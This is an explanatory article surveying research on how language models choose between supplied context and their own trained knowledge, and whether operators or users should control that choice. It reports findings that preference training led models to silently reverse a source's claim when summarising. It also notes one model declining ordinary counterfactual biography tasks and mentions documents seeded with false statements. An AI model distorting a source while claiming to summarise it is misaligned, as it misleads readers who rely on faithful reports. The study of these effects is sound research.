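# Letting operators and users choose whether a language model follows supplied text or its own knowledge

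## Two sources for one answer, and four views on choosing between them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The company that builds it, the developer, trains it on an enormous body of text, which adjusts billions of internal numbers called parameters. Facts that recur in the training text become encoded in these parameters, so the finished model can answer "Where is Paris?" with "France" without being given a document that contains the answer. Researchers call what a model can state this way its parametric knowledge, or simply its own knowledge.

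The other source is the text supplied with the question, called its context. This text might be an uploaded contract, a pasted article or a page from a search engine, and it becomes part of the prompt, the input that the model receives. Many products depend on context through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model writes its answer. Retrieval can give a model new information, such as the current price of a train ticket, without changing its parameters. A developer can change the parameters by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The effect, which could be a habit of trusting price lists, carries over into every later conversation.

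Usually the two sources agree, or only one of them contains an answer. A knowledge conflict occurs when they support different answers. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example, in which the context reads "Paris is in England" and the question is "Where is Paris?" A model answers "England" if it follows the context and "France" if it follows its parametric knowledge.

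Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) shaped much of how researchers now study such cases with *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took passages that answered a question, replaced the answer with another name, and asked the question again. For example, they changed a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 so that it named Taiwan instead. An altered passage like this is called a counterfactual context. It works as a test because the false answer appears only in the text, so a model that replies "Taiwan" has almost certainly taken it from there.

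Outside the lab, either source can be wrong. A model's knowledge can go out of date because facts change after training ends. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of the men's football world champions: "Argentina" was right from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, and a model trained before that match needs the context to correct its answer. But documents also contain mistakes, and some people plant false statements in them. In both cases, a sentence in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, and the contradiction alone doesn't show which is true.

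### Why one choice does not suit every task

The right source also depends on what the person wants, so detecting falsehoods perfectly would not be enough to choose it. Minder and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes a newspaper opinion article into the prompt and asks for its main argument. The answer should come from the article, even if the article is wrong, because a summary should not silently correct the author. If the user then asks for criticisms of the argument, the model has to draw on its own knowledge of the issue, because an opinion piece may present a misleading claim as settled fact.

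The answer a person wants for the Paris sentence also depends on their purpose. It is "England" for someone checking what a forged document asserts and "France" for someone planning a trip.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested this observation by holding the facts constant and varying the task. In one task, the model only had to copy out the sentence that answered a question. In others, it had to answer from the passage alone, answer from its own knowledge with the passage as a distraction, or report both positions. Conflict between the passage and the model's knowledge did little harm to copying but lowered accuracy wherever the task called for knowledge. Asking models to explain their answers, or repeating the context, made them rely more on the text. This helped when the text was the proper source and hurt when it was not, so a change that improves accuracy on one task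 can reduce it on another.

### What models do when nobody tells them

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports the highest rates of following the text. The experiment put one false sentence of the form "Paris is in England" before each of 450 factual questions and gave no instruction about sources. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 gave the false answer in 94 to 100% of cases, whether the subject was obscure or famous. But Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence for 95% of the obscure subjects and 72% of the famous ones.

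Without any added text, the five models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so in roughly half the cases there was no correct knowledge for the false sentence to displace. But missing knowledge cannot fully explain these figures. In a variant where the prompt first reminded the model of its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98% of the time, regardless of whether its earlier answer had been right.

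*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, only on questions that all five could reliably answer unaided, so ignorance could not explain why they followed a document. When a multiple-choice question came with a document that contradicted their own answer, the models still chose the document's answer in most cases. They did not do so on FaithEval, a set of questions whose false claims are blatant. Only about a third of the replies mentioned the conflict.

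Other tests give much lower numbers. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on several collections of questions paired with conflicting text. The model gave the text's answer 82% of the time on ParaConflict, 49% on NQ-Swap and 27% on MacNoise. Since the model was the same throughout, the differences must come from the tests. With the conflicting text removed, the model answered the ParaConflict and MacNoise questions with 100% accuracy, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the gap between those two.

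Part of the spread comes from how replies are scored. Lou and colleagues counted a reply as following the text only if it contained the text's answer and not the model's own. "The passage puts Paris in England, but it is in France" would count as following neither source. About 27% of replies on MacNoise fit neither category, compared with 2% on ParaConflict. A test that forces a choice between lettered options leaves far less room for such replies.

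The manner in which the false text is written matters more. The name-swapping method of Longpre and colleagues leaves the rest of the passage intact, and the rest often still points to the old answer. Their models, which date from 2021 and which they had trained specially for question answering, went back to the memorised answer up to 20% of the time after training on one dataset and up to 75% after training on another. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, saw the same stubbornness in ChatGPT and GPT-4 when they swapped "London" for "Washington D.C." in a sentence that went on to mention the Washington Monument. They then had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch, with no such leftovers. Given two of these and nothing on the other side, ChatGPT kept to its own answer in 3.7% of the cases in which it picked one of the two, and GPT-4 in 8.9%. (The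 prompts in this study told the models to use the evidence, so the figures describe something slightly different from an untouched default.)

Jeripity Venkata offers this as the reason the older studies disagree, and it probably explains much of the disagreement. A lone sentence such as "Paris is in England" also has no leftover details to reveal that it is false, which may be why models so often follow such a crude text. But the experiment did not vary the quality of the text, so it cannot confirm the explanation. Fouilhé and colleagues provide better support. In tests of 31 open models, they replaced a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (word fragments), and reliance on the context rose in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

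Models are also more likely to adopt a false answer from supplied text when they don't already know the correct one. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) asked each question first without any text and then with a false passage. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer on 33% of the questions it had first answered correctly and 76% of those it had not. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 63% and 92%. The prompt invited the models to use both sources and, where these disagreed, to give the answer they believed was correct. The rates are therefore probably lower than they would be without this instruction, but the gap between known and unknown facts carries over.

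Besides the fact and the passage, a model's choice of source can depend on whether it has already answered and how the question is phrased. When Jeripity Venkata let each model answer first and introduced the false sentence in the next turn, GPT-5.5 followed it in 84% of cases instead of 98%, and in 71% when the subject was famous. DeepSeek V3 dropped from about 96% to 53%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Fouilhé and colleagues compared "What is the capital of ...?" with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of ... is" and found that the wording alone changed the rate at which Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer by 95 percentage points.

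The same model may place Paris in England or in France depending on the polish of the passage, the turn of the conversation and the wording of the question, and most users don't deliberately control any of these. So the model's default behavior is not a policy in any useful sense. Everyone in the debate agrees that this is a poor way to decide, but they disagree about what should replace it.

### Four views, and where they part

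The proposals fall into four groups.

- Relevant context always wins. The developer builds this rule in by training, as in the method known as knowledge-aware fine-tuning, and the model uses its own knowledge only when the supplied text has no bearing on the question.
- The model judges each conflict. It weighs the text against what it learned in training, for instance by how confident it is in its own answer, and gives whichever answer it finds better supported.
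- Someone sets the source explicitly. An instruction, a product setting or a number tells the model whether to answer from the context or from its own knowledge, and the setting can differ from one use to the next. Minder and colleagues argue for this on the ground that the best degree of reliance varies with the use, and they trained models on prompts that carry such an instruction.
- The model shows both answers, "England according to the text, France according to my own knowledge", and leaves the choice to the reader.

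These views can be partly combined. A product could show both answers unless a user asked for one, and an explicit setting needs a default, which could come from one of the other views. But the views differ on who decides. Under a fixed rule, the developer decides once for everybody. A judging model decides separately for each question, while showing both answers leaves the decision to the reader. An explicit setting gives the decision to whoever controls the setting, which leads to three disputes.

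Most basically, a setting is useful only if the model obeys it, and a model that has both answers available may give the wrong one despite its instructions. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge and treat the passage as a distraction. It chose the right answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that knowledge, but only 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it. With an implausible passage, accuracy was 71.8%, so the instruction had some effect. The effect was weakest when the text was most convincing, which is also when a user would find the error hardest to notice.

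Even if the model obeys the setting, the setting may not be any better than a sensible fixed default. To choose the position well, a person must know something about the text or the task that a general rule leaves out. In the newspaper case the user plainly does, because it is clear which source a summary needs and which source criticism needs. With a stack of retrieved documents, the user often doesn't know which are sound and may be asking in order to find out. A setting in the wrong position turns an occasional error into a consistent one. Defenders of a fixed rule can also argue that a control most people never touch is in practice a default.

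The last dispute is about who should control the choice. The developer that trains the model, the operator that builds a product on it, and the user who types the question all have a claim, and their interests can diverge. Suppose an airline runs a help service that answers questions about its refund policy. The airline, as operator, has good reason to want every answer taken from the policy text. A passenger has equally good reason to want to be told that the text is out of date, and may not know that a setting keeps the model from mentioning it. At present the developer has the most control, at least over whether the model mentions a conflict. Luo and colleagues observe that developers set these disclosure defaults unilaterally and that users have no reliable way to change them beyond improvised prompting.

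## The case for a fixed rule that relevant text wins

The main attraction of a rule that relevant text always wins is that it makes corrections cheap. When the airline shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, an employee edits one page and every later answer changes with it. Training the new figure into the model would cost far more. Li, Rawat and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022) that retraining can also disturb knowledge that was fine before. Preparing a corrected training set is difficult too, because a single fact may appear in the training text in many wordings, or only by implication. They suggest leaving the model unchanged and putting a list of corrections in the prompt, which works only if the model reliably follows the list over its memory.

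Answers that come from a text are also easier to check, because a reader only has to read the text to see whether it supports them, while finding out whether a statement is true can take any amount of research. Nobody can promise to eliminate factual errors in general, but He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, argue that because support is easier to check, developers ought to be able to eliminate statements that the supplied text doesn't support.

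A fixed rule would also make answers more predictable. By default, a model may switch sources because a passage is more fluent or a question is worded differently. If models reliably followed the rule, the airline could learn what its help service will tell passengers by reading its own policy. The drawback is that a wrong page produces a wrong answer. Lai and Huang found that all five models tested on older events adopted more false answers when a prompt told them to check a passage and then answer from it. Defenders of the rule can accept this and reply that people can inspect and correct documents but can't proofread a model's parameters.

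### Training a model to put the text first

Longpre and colleagues, who devised the name-swapping test, also tried it as a remedy. They measured how stubborn a model was with a memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the model gives the original answer after the swap, and $p_s$ is how often it gives the substitute. Both include only questions that the model answered correctly with the unaltered passage. In the experiments, the ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% to at least 50% as models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

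The remedy was to enlarge the training set by about a quarter with swapped passages, marking the substitute as the right answer. On questions from the training set, the ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy with unaltered passages rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on questions whose answers did not appear in training, and from 21.4% to 25.8% on a separate set of news questions. Accuracy fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions, where memorised answers had been an advantage.

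This training has a side effect. A model that learns only to trust passages may pull an answer out of any passage, including one that the search system retrieved by mistake. Li and colleagues therefore trained for both situations at once, with a method that they named knowledge-aware fine-tuning. It aims at this order of priority:

relevant context > the model's own knowledge > irrelevant context

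They count a text as relevant only if it logically entails an answer. A passage on how Norman art survives in Britain is therefore irrelevant to the question of how British art has survived in Normandy, even though it shares most of the question's words. Other models answered "stonework or metalwork", a phrase from the passage.

Two equations express the order as a training target. Let $M$ be the model before fine-tuning and $M'$ the model after, $q$ the question, $c$ the context and $a$ the answer that the context supports. The label $r$ is 1 if the context is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and the plus sign joins two pieces of text.

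$$r = 1: \quad M'(c + q) = a$$

$$r = 0: \quad M'(c + q) = M(q)$$

The first line trains the model to answer from relevant text. The second trains it to ignore an irrelevant passage and give the same answer it gave before fine-tuning, when it saw only the question. The model never receives $r$, so it has to judge relevance from the passage and the question, and it learns to output this judgment with its answer.

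| Supplied context | Answer the model learns to give | Label it learns to add |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The correct answer | From context |
| Counterfactual | The false answer in the passage | From context |
| Irrelevant | Its own answer from before fine-tuning | Irrelevant context |
| Empty | Its own answer from before fine-tuning | Empty context |

When the context is irrelevant or empty, the model is trained to give its old answer, even if that answer is wrong. This is meant to avoid a problem with most question-answering datasets, where the target is the correct answer whether or not the passage contains it. A model trained on them learns that answers often come from somewhere other than the passage, and it then ignores passages that do contain the answer. Li and colleagues call the ordinary practice of training on such datasets noisy fine-tuning, and they used it as their main comparison.

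The researchers used T5 XXL, a Google language model, to make the counterfactual passages. They prompted it with a game of writing fake answers and some examples. For a question about where officials met to dissolve the Warsaw Pact, whose real answer was "Hungary", T5 generated "Russia". The researchers discarded fakes that were too long or too similar to the real answer, then replaced every "Hungary" in the passage with "Russia".

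They tested two T5 models and three sizes of PaLM, a larger Google model. They measured controllability as how often a model gave the false answer in a counterfactual passage, using only questions that all five models could answer correctly from memory. They measured robustness as how often a model avoided taking an answer from an irrelevant passage. On the largest model, PaLM 540B, knowledge-aware fine-tuning scored 24 times as high as noisy fine-tuning on controllability and 6 times as high on robustness.

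Those multiples are high largely because the baseline was weak. No score can exceed 100%, so the noisily trained model must have followed the counterfactual text at most about 4% of the time and resisted irrelevant passages at most about 17% of the time. Robustness improved by a factor of 1.6 compared with PaLM 540B before any fine-tuning.

A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues is more informative about causes. They removed every counterfactual passage and varied only the amount of noise, meaning training examples whose target answer does not follow from the text. PaLM 62B scored 15% on controllability after noisy fine-tuning, 20% with a crude relevance filter, 33% with a stricter one, and 52% when they also dropped TriviaQA, a dataset whose passages came from an imperfect search system. T5 XXL scored 37%, 51%, 54% and 69% in the same four conditions. So a good part of the tendency to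 ignore documents comes from noisy training data, and a developer can reduce it without adding counterfactual passages.

Training on invented answers, such as that the Warsaw Pact dissolved itself in Russia, mostly did not lead the models to repeat them when no passage was supplied. PaLM 540B gave the invented answer to 0.7% of the questions after fine-tuning, compared with 0.6% before. The largest rise, in the smaller T5 model, was from 6.1% to 7.2%.

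All the controllability and robustness figures were calculated by counting shared words. A reply counted as following a counterfactual passage if it contained more than 80% of the words in the false answer, leaving out common words such as "the". "Hungary, although the passage has Russia" would therefore pass, even though it doesn't adopt the passage's answer. A correct paraphrase would fail if it used different words. With an irrelevant passage, a reply succeeded if fewer than half of its words appeared in the passage, so a wrong answer that came from elsewhere also counted as a success. The fine-tuned models gave short replies in a set format, which reduces these errors. The same scoring would be much less reliable for a chatbot that answers in paragraphs.

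### Two meanings of "controllable"

The "working memory" in the title of Li and colleagues' paper is the temporary activity that a prompt produces inside the model, as opposed to the long-term memory in its parameters. "Controllable" comes from control theory, where a system is controllable if outside inputs can drive it into every possible state. Here the outside input is the supplied passage. If changing "Hungary" to "Russia" in the passage changes the answer, the model is controllable in this sense, and whoever wrote or selected the passage controls it.

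Li and colleagues call a model controllable if it follows relevant text over its own knowledge. Minder and colleagues use the word for a model that lets a person choose the source through an explicit instruction in the prompt. These two properties can exclude each other. A model with a perfect score on Li and colleagues' test would follow a relevant passage every time, even when instructed to disregard it. Operators and users could not reverse this priority, because it is set in the model's parameters.

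Users can still influence the answer indirectly by replacing the document or deleting it, since the model answers from its own knowledge when the context is empty. But this doesn't help the newspaper reader who asks whether a claim in the article is true. The article has to stay in the prompt for the question to make sense, and because it contains an answer, the rule makes the model repeat the article's claim.

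Li and colleagues themselves proposed two ways to go further. The first was a longer ranking, with some documents above the model's own knowledge and others below it. The second was to borrow a technique from image generators so that people could tune the strength of the context after training. The longer ranking would still be a fixed rule, but the second idea would create an adjustable setting.

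### How later training wears the habit away

A developer who builds in the rule also has to preserve it through the rest of training, and ordinary training tends to weaken it. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked models through instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant by training it on examples of requests and good responses. On questions with counterfactual contexts, Llama2-7B's reliance on the context rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%, even though many of the training examples include a document. Its scores on standard tests kept rising during the decline. Telling the model in the prompt to prioritise the context did not prevent the drop.

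The cause is training examples that the model can answer without the document. Suppose one passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, another says that Einstein did, and the model is asked which instrument each person played. The model needs the passage to answer about Emmy, but it may already know the answer for Einstein. Early in training, the errors on examples like Emmy's are large, and correcting them teaches the model to read the passage. Once those errors shrink, examples like Einstein's have the most influence on training, and the model can improve on them by using what it already knows.

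Goyal and colleagues proved a version of this for a transformer (the network design behind today's language models) with a single layer. Let $p_c$ be the probability of the context's answer and $p_a$ that of the memorised answer when the two conflict. Under simplifying assumptions, the ratio

$$\frac{p_c}{p_c + p_a}$$

is higher after the first training step than before it, and lower again after the second. Their experiments on full-sized models point the same way. Removing examples about countries and capitals did not stop reliance on context from falling in a test about capitals, so newly memorised facts were not to blame. Keeping only examples that came with a context didn't stop it either. But when they removed the quarter of the examples that the model could most easily answer without the context, reliance barely fell.

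Training on counterfactual passages helped less than Longpre and colleagues' results would suggest. Goyal and colleagues added such passages to one instruction set, at 10% of its size, and the model followed altered biographies more often. It got no better at handling other kinds of conflict, such as an instruction to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Its accuracy on SQuAD, a standard reading test with truthful passages, dropped from 76% to 62%. Li and colleagues had seen no such loss on regular questions. The training mixture may explain the difference, since Li and colleagues gave relevant true passages eight times the weight of counterfactual ones in their SQuAD examples.

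The same erosion occurs with current training methods. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes its own answers and a larger one corrects it as it writes. The questions were about scientific papers, each of which also had an edited version that supported a different answer. Distillation raised the small model's accuracy on the original papers from 49.0% to 52.4% but lowered it on the edited ones from 44.5% to 39.2%. When the model had answered correctly from the original, it kept that answer after the edit 35.8% of the time, up from 20.1% before distillation. A developer who measured only accuracy on the original papers would have seen an improvement.

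Their fix, similar to the 2021 one, was to train on both the original and edited versions of each paper, so that no single memorised answer could be right for both. This recovered 54 to 66% of the accuracy lost on edited papers and kept 80 to 85% of the gain on the originals, across two datasets and two model sizes.

Training on preferences can do more damage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the response marked as better more likely. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with the model's existing beliefs. Before DPO, Tulu-3 70B's summaries were faithful 4.2 percentage points more often when the document agreed with those beliefs than when it conflicted with them. After DPO, the gap was 31.2 points.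 Among summaries of conflicting documents on safety-related topics, the share that silently reversed the source's claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, 32.3 points, when given a plain request for a summary. The same model had followed nearly every false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's test, so its resistance to supplied text probably depends on the subject and the task. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that faithful summaries of objectionable sources were labeled as the worse response in the preference data. If so, the problem comes from the choice of pairs, and training on different pairs should have the opposite effect.

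### Training it back in

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built such pairs. They altered facts in passages about well-known people and places, then wrote one response that followed the passage and one that stuck to reality. In one example, the passage makes the English footballer Bobby Moore an American and names Željko Komšić as president of the United States. The question asks who is head of state of the country where Moore holds citizenship. The faithful response ends in "Željko Komšić" and the stubborn one in "Charles III". Training then applies the standard DPO loss, which starts from how much probability each response $y$ has gained since training began:

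$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss then compares the gains of the two responses, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g(y_w) - g(y_l))\big)\big]$$

$x$ is the passage with its question, $y_w$ is the faithful response and $y_l$ is the stubborn one. $\pi_\theta$ gives a response's probability under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives its probability under the starting model. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The loss falls as the faithful response becomes more probable relative to the stubborn one.

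On passages with a single altered fact, the share of replies giving the passage's answer rose from 61.5% to 92.3% for Llama2-7B and from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2-7B. Bi and colleagues report relative gains of 35% to 280% across four models. The 280% is Qwen2-7B's average over three tests, and most of it comes from the hardest test, where the score rose from 10.0% to 54.9%. Bi and colleagues scored more strictly than Li and colleagues did, because they did not count replies that rejected the passage's answer or also gave the real one. On TruthfulQA, which tests factual accuracy without documents, no score dropped by much more than two points.

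Training Qwen2-7B only on faithful responses, without contrasting them with responses that stuck to the model's own knowledge, left it almost unchanged at 24.8%. Bi and colleagues conclude that the model learns to follow the text from this contrast. That explanation must be incomplete, because Li and colleagues had large gains without any comparisons.

Context-DPO also covers only half of the 2022 rule. All its training passages are relevant to the question, so they don't teach the model to ignore irrelevant ones. Ignoring irrelevant text may be the harder half to learn. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), a model fine-tuned on questions with a counterfactual premise soon learned to repeat whatever name the premise contained. It never did well when the premise was irrelevant, although irrelevant premises were just as common in its training data.

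Precise Information Control, a method from He and colleagues, extends the rule beyond short answers to whole biographies, summaries and explanations. It gives the model a list of short statements that a reader could verify separately. The response may not add anything to them, even from the model's own knowledge. In the full setting, the response must include every statement, while in the partial setting it may leave some out. The prompt specifies which setting applies, so a user has some say in how much of the text the response uses.

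They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples in this format. For the preference stage, they randomly dropped some statements from each list and had the model write a second response from the shorter list. The original response is better when the prompt contains the full list, and the second is better when it contains the short one, so only the supplied statements determine which response is right.

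The full setting is scored by F1, which combines how much of the response the list supports with how much of the list the response covers. Training raised this score from 69.1% to 91.0%, about level with the much larger GPT-4o at 90.5%. In the partial setting, which counts only support, the score rose from 73.6% to 93.3%. The hardest task asked for biographies with swapped identities, such as Oscar Wilde as a pioneer of quantum mechanics. On this task, the trained model scored 81.0%, up from 23.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.0% because it generally declined to write the biographies.

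Despite high average scores, only 28.0% of the trained model's responses in the full setting were free of any addition or omission. In the partial setting, 52.9% contained nothing unsupported, down from 57.8% before the preference stage. With real search results, though, the model's responses to ambiguous questions with several right answers included 61.5% of those answers, compared with 52.5% for the Llama model it came from.

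Another weakness of scoring only for support, as in the partial setting, is that a model can do well by writing very little. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) measured this by checking models' outputs against complete lists of the facts they should report. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the best-supported statements of the models compared, at 0.89 out of 1, but covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts and ranked last when coverage was also scored. Small models (1 to 7 billion parameters) fine-tuned for the task scored about 0.98 on support and coverage combined. In English, without such training, Grok 4.3 scored 0.858 and Claude Sonnet 0.805.

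## The case for letting the model judge each conflict

A model that always follows relevant text also repeats that text's mistakes. In May 2024, a search engine returned answers that recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and eating a rock every day. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, trace the first answer to a joke in a forum thread and the second to a satirical article. Both answers were faithful to the retrieved pages, so a model that always followed the text would have given them too.

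Always trusting the model would be no better. On Pham Van and Tran's questions, which are drawn from the public database Wikidata, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right 43.4% of the time without any context and wrong 44.6% of the time. A person also can't pick the source for every question a busy help service answers. The model has some evidence about both sources. It can compare a passage with related facts it learned in training, and its answers to a repeated question tend to vary more when it is guessing. Supporters of this view conclude that the model should decide each conflict individually.

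### Situated faithfulness

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, named this goal situated faithfulness: the model should answer correctly whether the context is right or wrong. They asked each question once with a correct passage and once with a false one, then averaged the two accuracies:

$$SF = \frac{Acc_t + Acc_f}{2}$$

$Acc_t$ is accuracy with true passages, and $Acc_f$ is accuracy with false ones. A false passage can't give the model a correct answer it doesn't already know, so $Acc_f$ can't exceed the model's accuracy without context.

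GPT-4o scored 53.9% across six sets of questions when given a standard prompt to use the context. It answered 70.8% correctly with no context, so it would have done better by ignoring every document. This is partly because half the passages were false, far more than most businesses would accept in their own files.

Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. In the rule-based kind, a program applies a cutoff to a confidence score, for example keeping the model's own answer if its probability is above 50%. In the self-guided kind, the prompt states that the passage may be wrong, and the model weighs the two sources itself. In one version, the model writes an answer from each source and then reasons in writing about which to trust. Self-guided reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 24.2 points, to 78.1%, while the best rule reached 74.3%. For the much smaller Llama-3-8B, the best rule did better,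 scoring 58.7% against 55.7% for self-guided reasoning.

In one example, Llama was asked where Richard Daley was mayor for 21 years. It correctly listed his years in office in Chicago, but then accepted a false passage naming Philadelphia. Huang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train it on pairs of arguments it had written, one defending the correct source and the other the wrong one. After training, its score rose to 62.4%, and it answered "Chicago" to the same question.

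On FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, written reasoning raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 2.3% to 47.0% when the passages were false, but lowered it from 96.3% to 82.7% when they were true. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the documents are wrong.

### Deciding word by word

These models date from 2024, and later methods don't depend on written reasoning. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, move the decision into the choice of each token. Their method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), has the model calculate the probabilities of the next token twice, from the question alone ($p_{\text{pri}}$) and from the question with its context ($p_{\text{ctx}}$). It then combines them for every candidate token $y$:

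$$q(y) \propto p_{\text{pri}}(y)^{1-\tau}\, p_{\text{ctx}}(y)^{\tau}$$

At $\tau = 0$ the model answers from its own knowledge, and at $\tau = 1$ it reads the context as usual. Values in between mix the two. Values above 1 push the model further towards the context by penalising tokens it favoured without the context. An earlier method, context-aware decoding, always uses a value above 1, so it amplifies the influence of false passages as much as that of true ones.

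ARR picks a new $\tau$ for each token. Its routing signal compares how strongly the model favours its top choice with and without the context:

$$g = \max_y p_{\text{ctx}}(y) - \max_y p_{\text{pri}}(y)$$

If $g$ is positive, ARR sets $\tau = 1 + s$. Otherwise, it sets $\tau = 1 - s$. The strength $s$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, scaled to run from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

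Suppose a model is asked where Paris is. Without context, it gives "France" a probability of 90% and "England" 2%. After it reads "Paris is in England", it gives them 20% and 70%. Its top answer is less probable with the context (70%) than without it (90%), so $g$ is negative. $s$ is about 0.47, which makes $\tau$ about 0.53, and the combined probabilities are roughly 65% for "France" and 21% for "England". If a more persuasive passage raised "England" to 95%, $g$ would become positive and ARR would push the model even further towards the false answer.

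To test the method, Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench from 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms. They first put each fact to a model in three wordings without context. A fact counts as known if the model gets all three right and as unknown if it gets all three wrong, and they discard the rest. They then test three situations, with 400 questions in each:

- Correction: the model is wrong and the passage is right.
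- Resistance: the model is right and the passage is wrong.
- Agreement: both are right.

The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, first with ordinary reading and then with ARR. The last column shows how the models did on the resistance questions with the false passage removed.

| Model | Correction | Resistance | Agreement | Resistance questions, no passage |
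|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.50 → 75.00 | 4.50 → 33.25 | 64.75 → 76.75 | 91.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.25 → 88.00 | 5.25 → 22.50 | 82.75 → 82.00 | 71.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.50 → 85.75 | 1.00 → 15.75 | 86.00 → 88.25 | 74.25 |
| Llama2-13B | 86.50 → 84.25 | 1.75 → 17.00 | 93.75 → 93.75 | 94.25 |

Resistance improved greatly in relative terms, but the models still lost most of the answers they knew. Correction fell by 2 to 4 points in three of the four models, although Jiang and colleagues say that ARR does not sacrifice it. In the fourth, the chat version of Llama2-13B, correction fell by 17.8 points while resistance rose by only 10.5. Qwen2.5-7B's score also fell from 60.35% to 48.38% on Natural Questions, a standard test with trustworthy passages.

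The direction of the adjustment mattered more than its size. With $s$ fixed at 0.5, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.9% over the three situations, compared with 63.3% for full ARR and 58.8% for ordinary reading. ARR needs the model's token probabilities, so an operator can't add it to a model offered only through a service that returns only text.

### Training and guiding the judgment

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, build the judgment into the parameters instead. Their method, Knowledgeable-R1, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If a document is always in the prompt, the model rarely tries answering from its own knowledge, so training has few such answers to reward. Knowledgeable-R1 therefore uses three kinds of practice:

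- The model answers without context, and training rewards correct recall.
- The model answers with context, and training rewards correct use of it.
- Training takes an answer that the model wrote without context and, if it is correct, makes the model more likely to give it when the context is present.

Training compares the rewards $R$ of the last two kinds in a single pool $U$:

$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(U)}{\text{std}(U) + \varepsilon}$$

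The tiny number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Training makes an answer more likely if its $A$ is positive and less likely if its $A$ is negative. Because answers based on context often receive higher rewards, this comparison alone would train the model to neglect its own knowledge. Lin and colleagues therefore multiply the penalties on own-knowledge answers by a factor between 0.01 and 1 that adjusts automatically during training. On their main dataset it settled at 0.01 within eight steps, almost eliminating the penalties. The method thus deliberately favours the model's own knowledge, and much of its benefit depends on this. Without the adjustable factor, accuracy fell from 79.6% to 52.2% on one set of questions where the model's own knowledge was right and the context was wrong.

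The training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on three sets of false passages from 8–13% to 29–44%. It also raised accuracy with true passages by 6.5 to 9.4 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning did about two points better on two of the three sets of true passages, but Lin and colleagues could close that gap by giving the context-based answers more weight. A developer who trains a model to judge still decides how much it should favour each source.

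In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to make the judgment visible with a framework called TCR. It gives the model three scores: whether the question and context concern the same subject, whether they are factually consistent, and how likely the model is to know the answer unaided. Two small networks trained on paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated sentences produce the first two scores. TCR converts all three into a short learned prefix to the prompt and leaves the main model unchanged.

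Llama-3-8B with TCR answered 54.8% of Natural Questions correctly when given the top Google result as context, compared with 51.2% for the best competing method. The model replaced its own answer with the one in the context about 42% of the time when the third score was below 0.3, but only 4% of the time when it was above 0.7. Ye and colleagues turn this into a readable rule that the model should trust its memory when the score is above 0.7 and examine the context otherwise.

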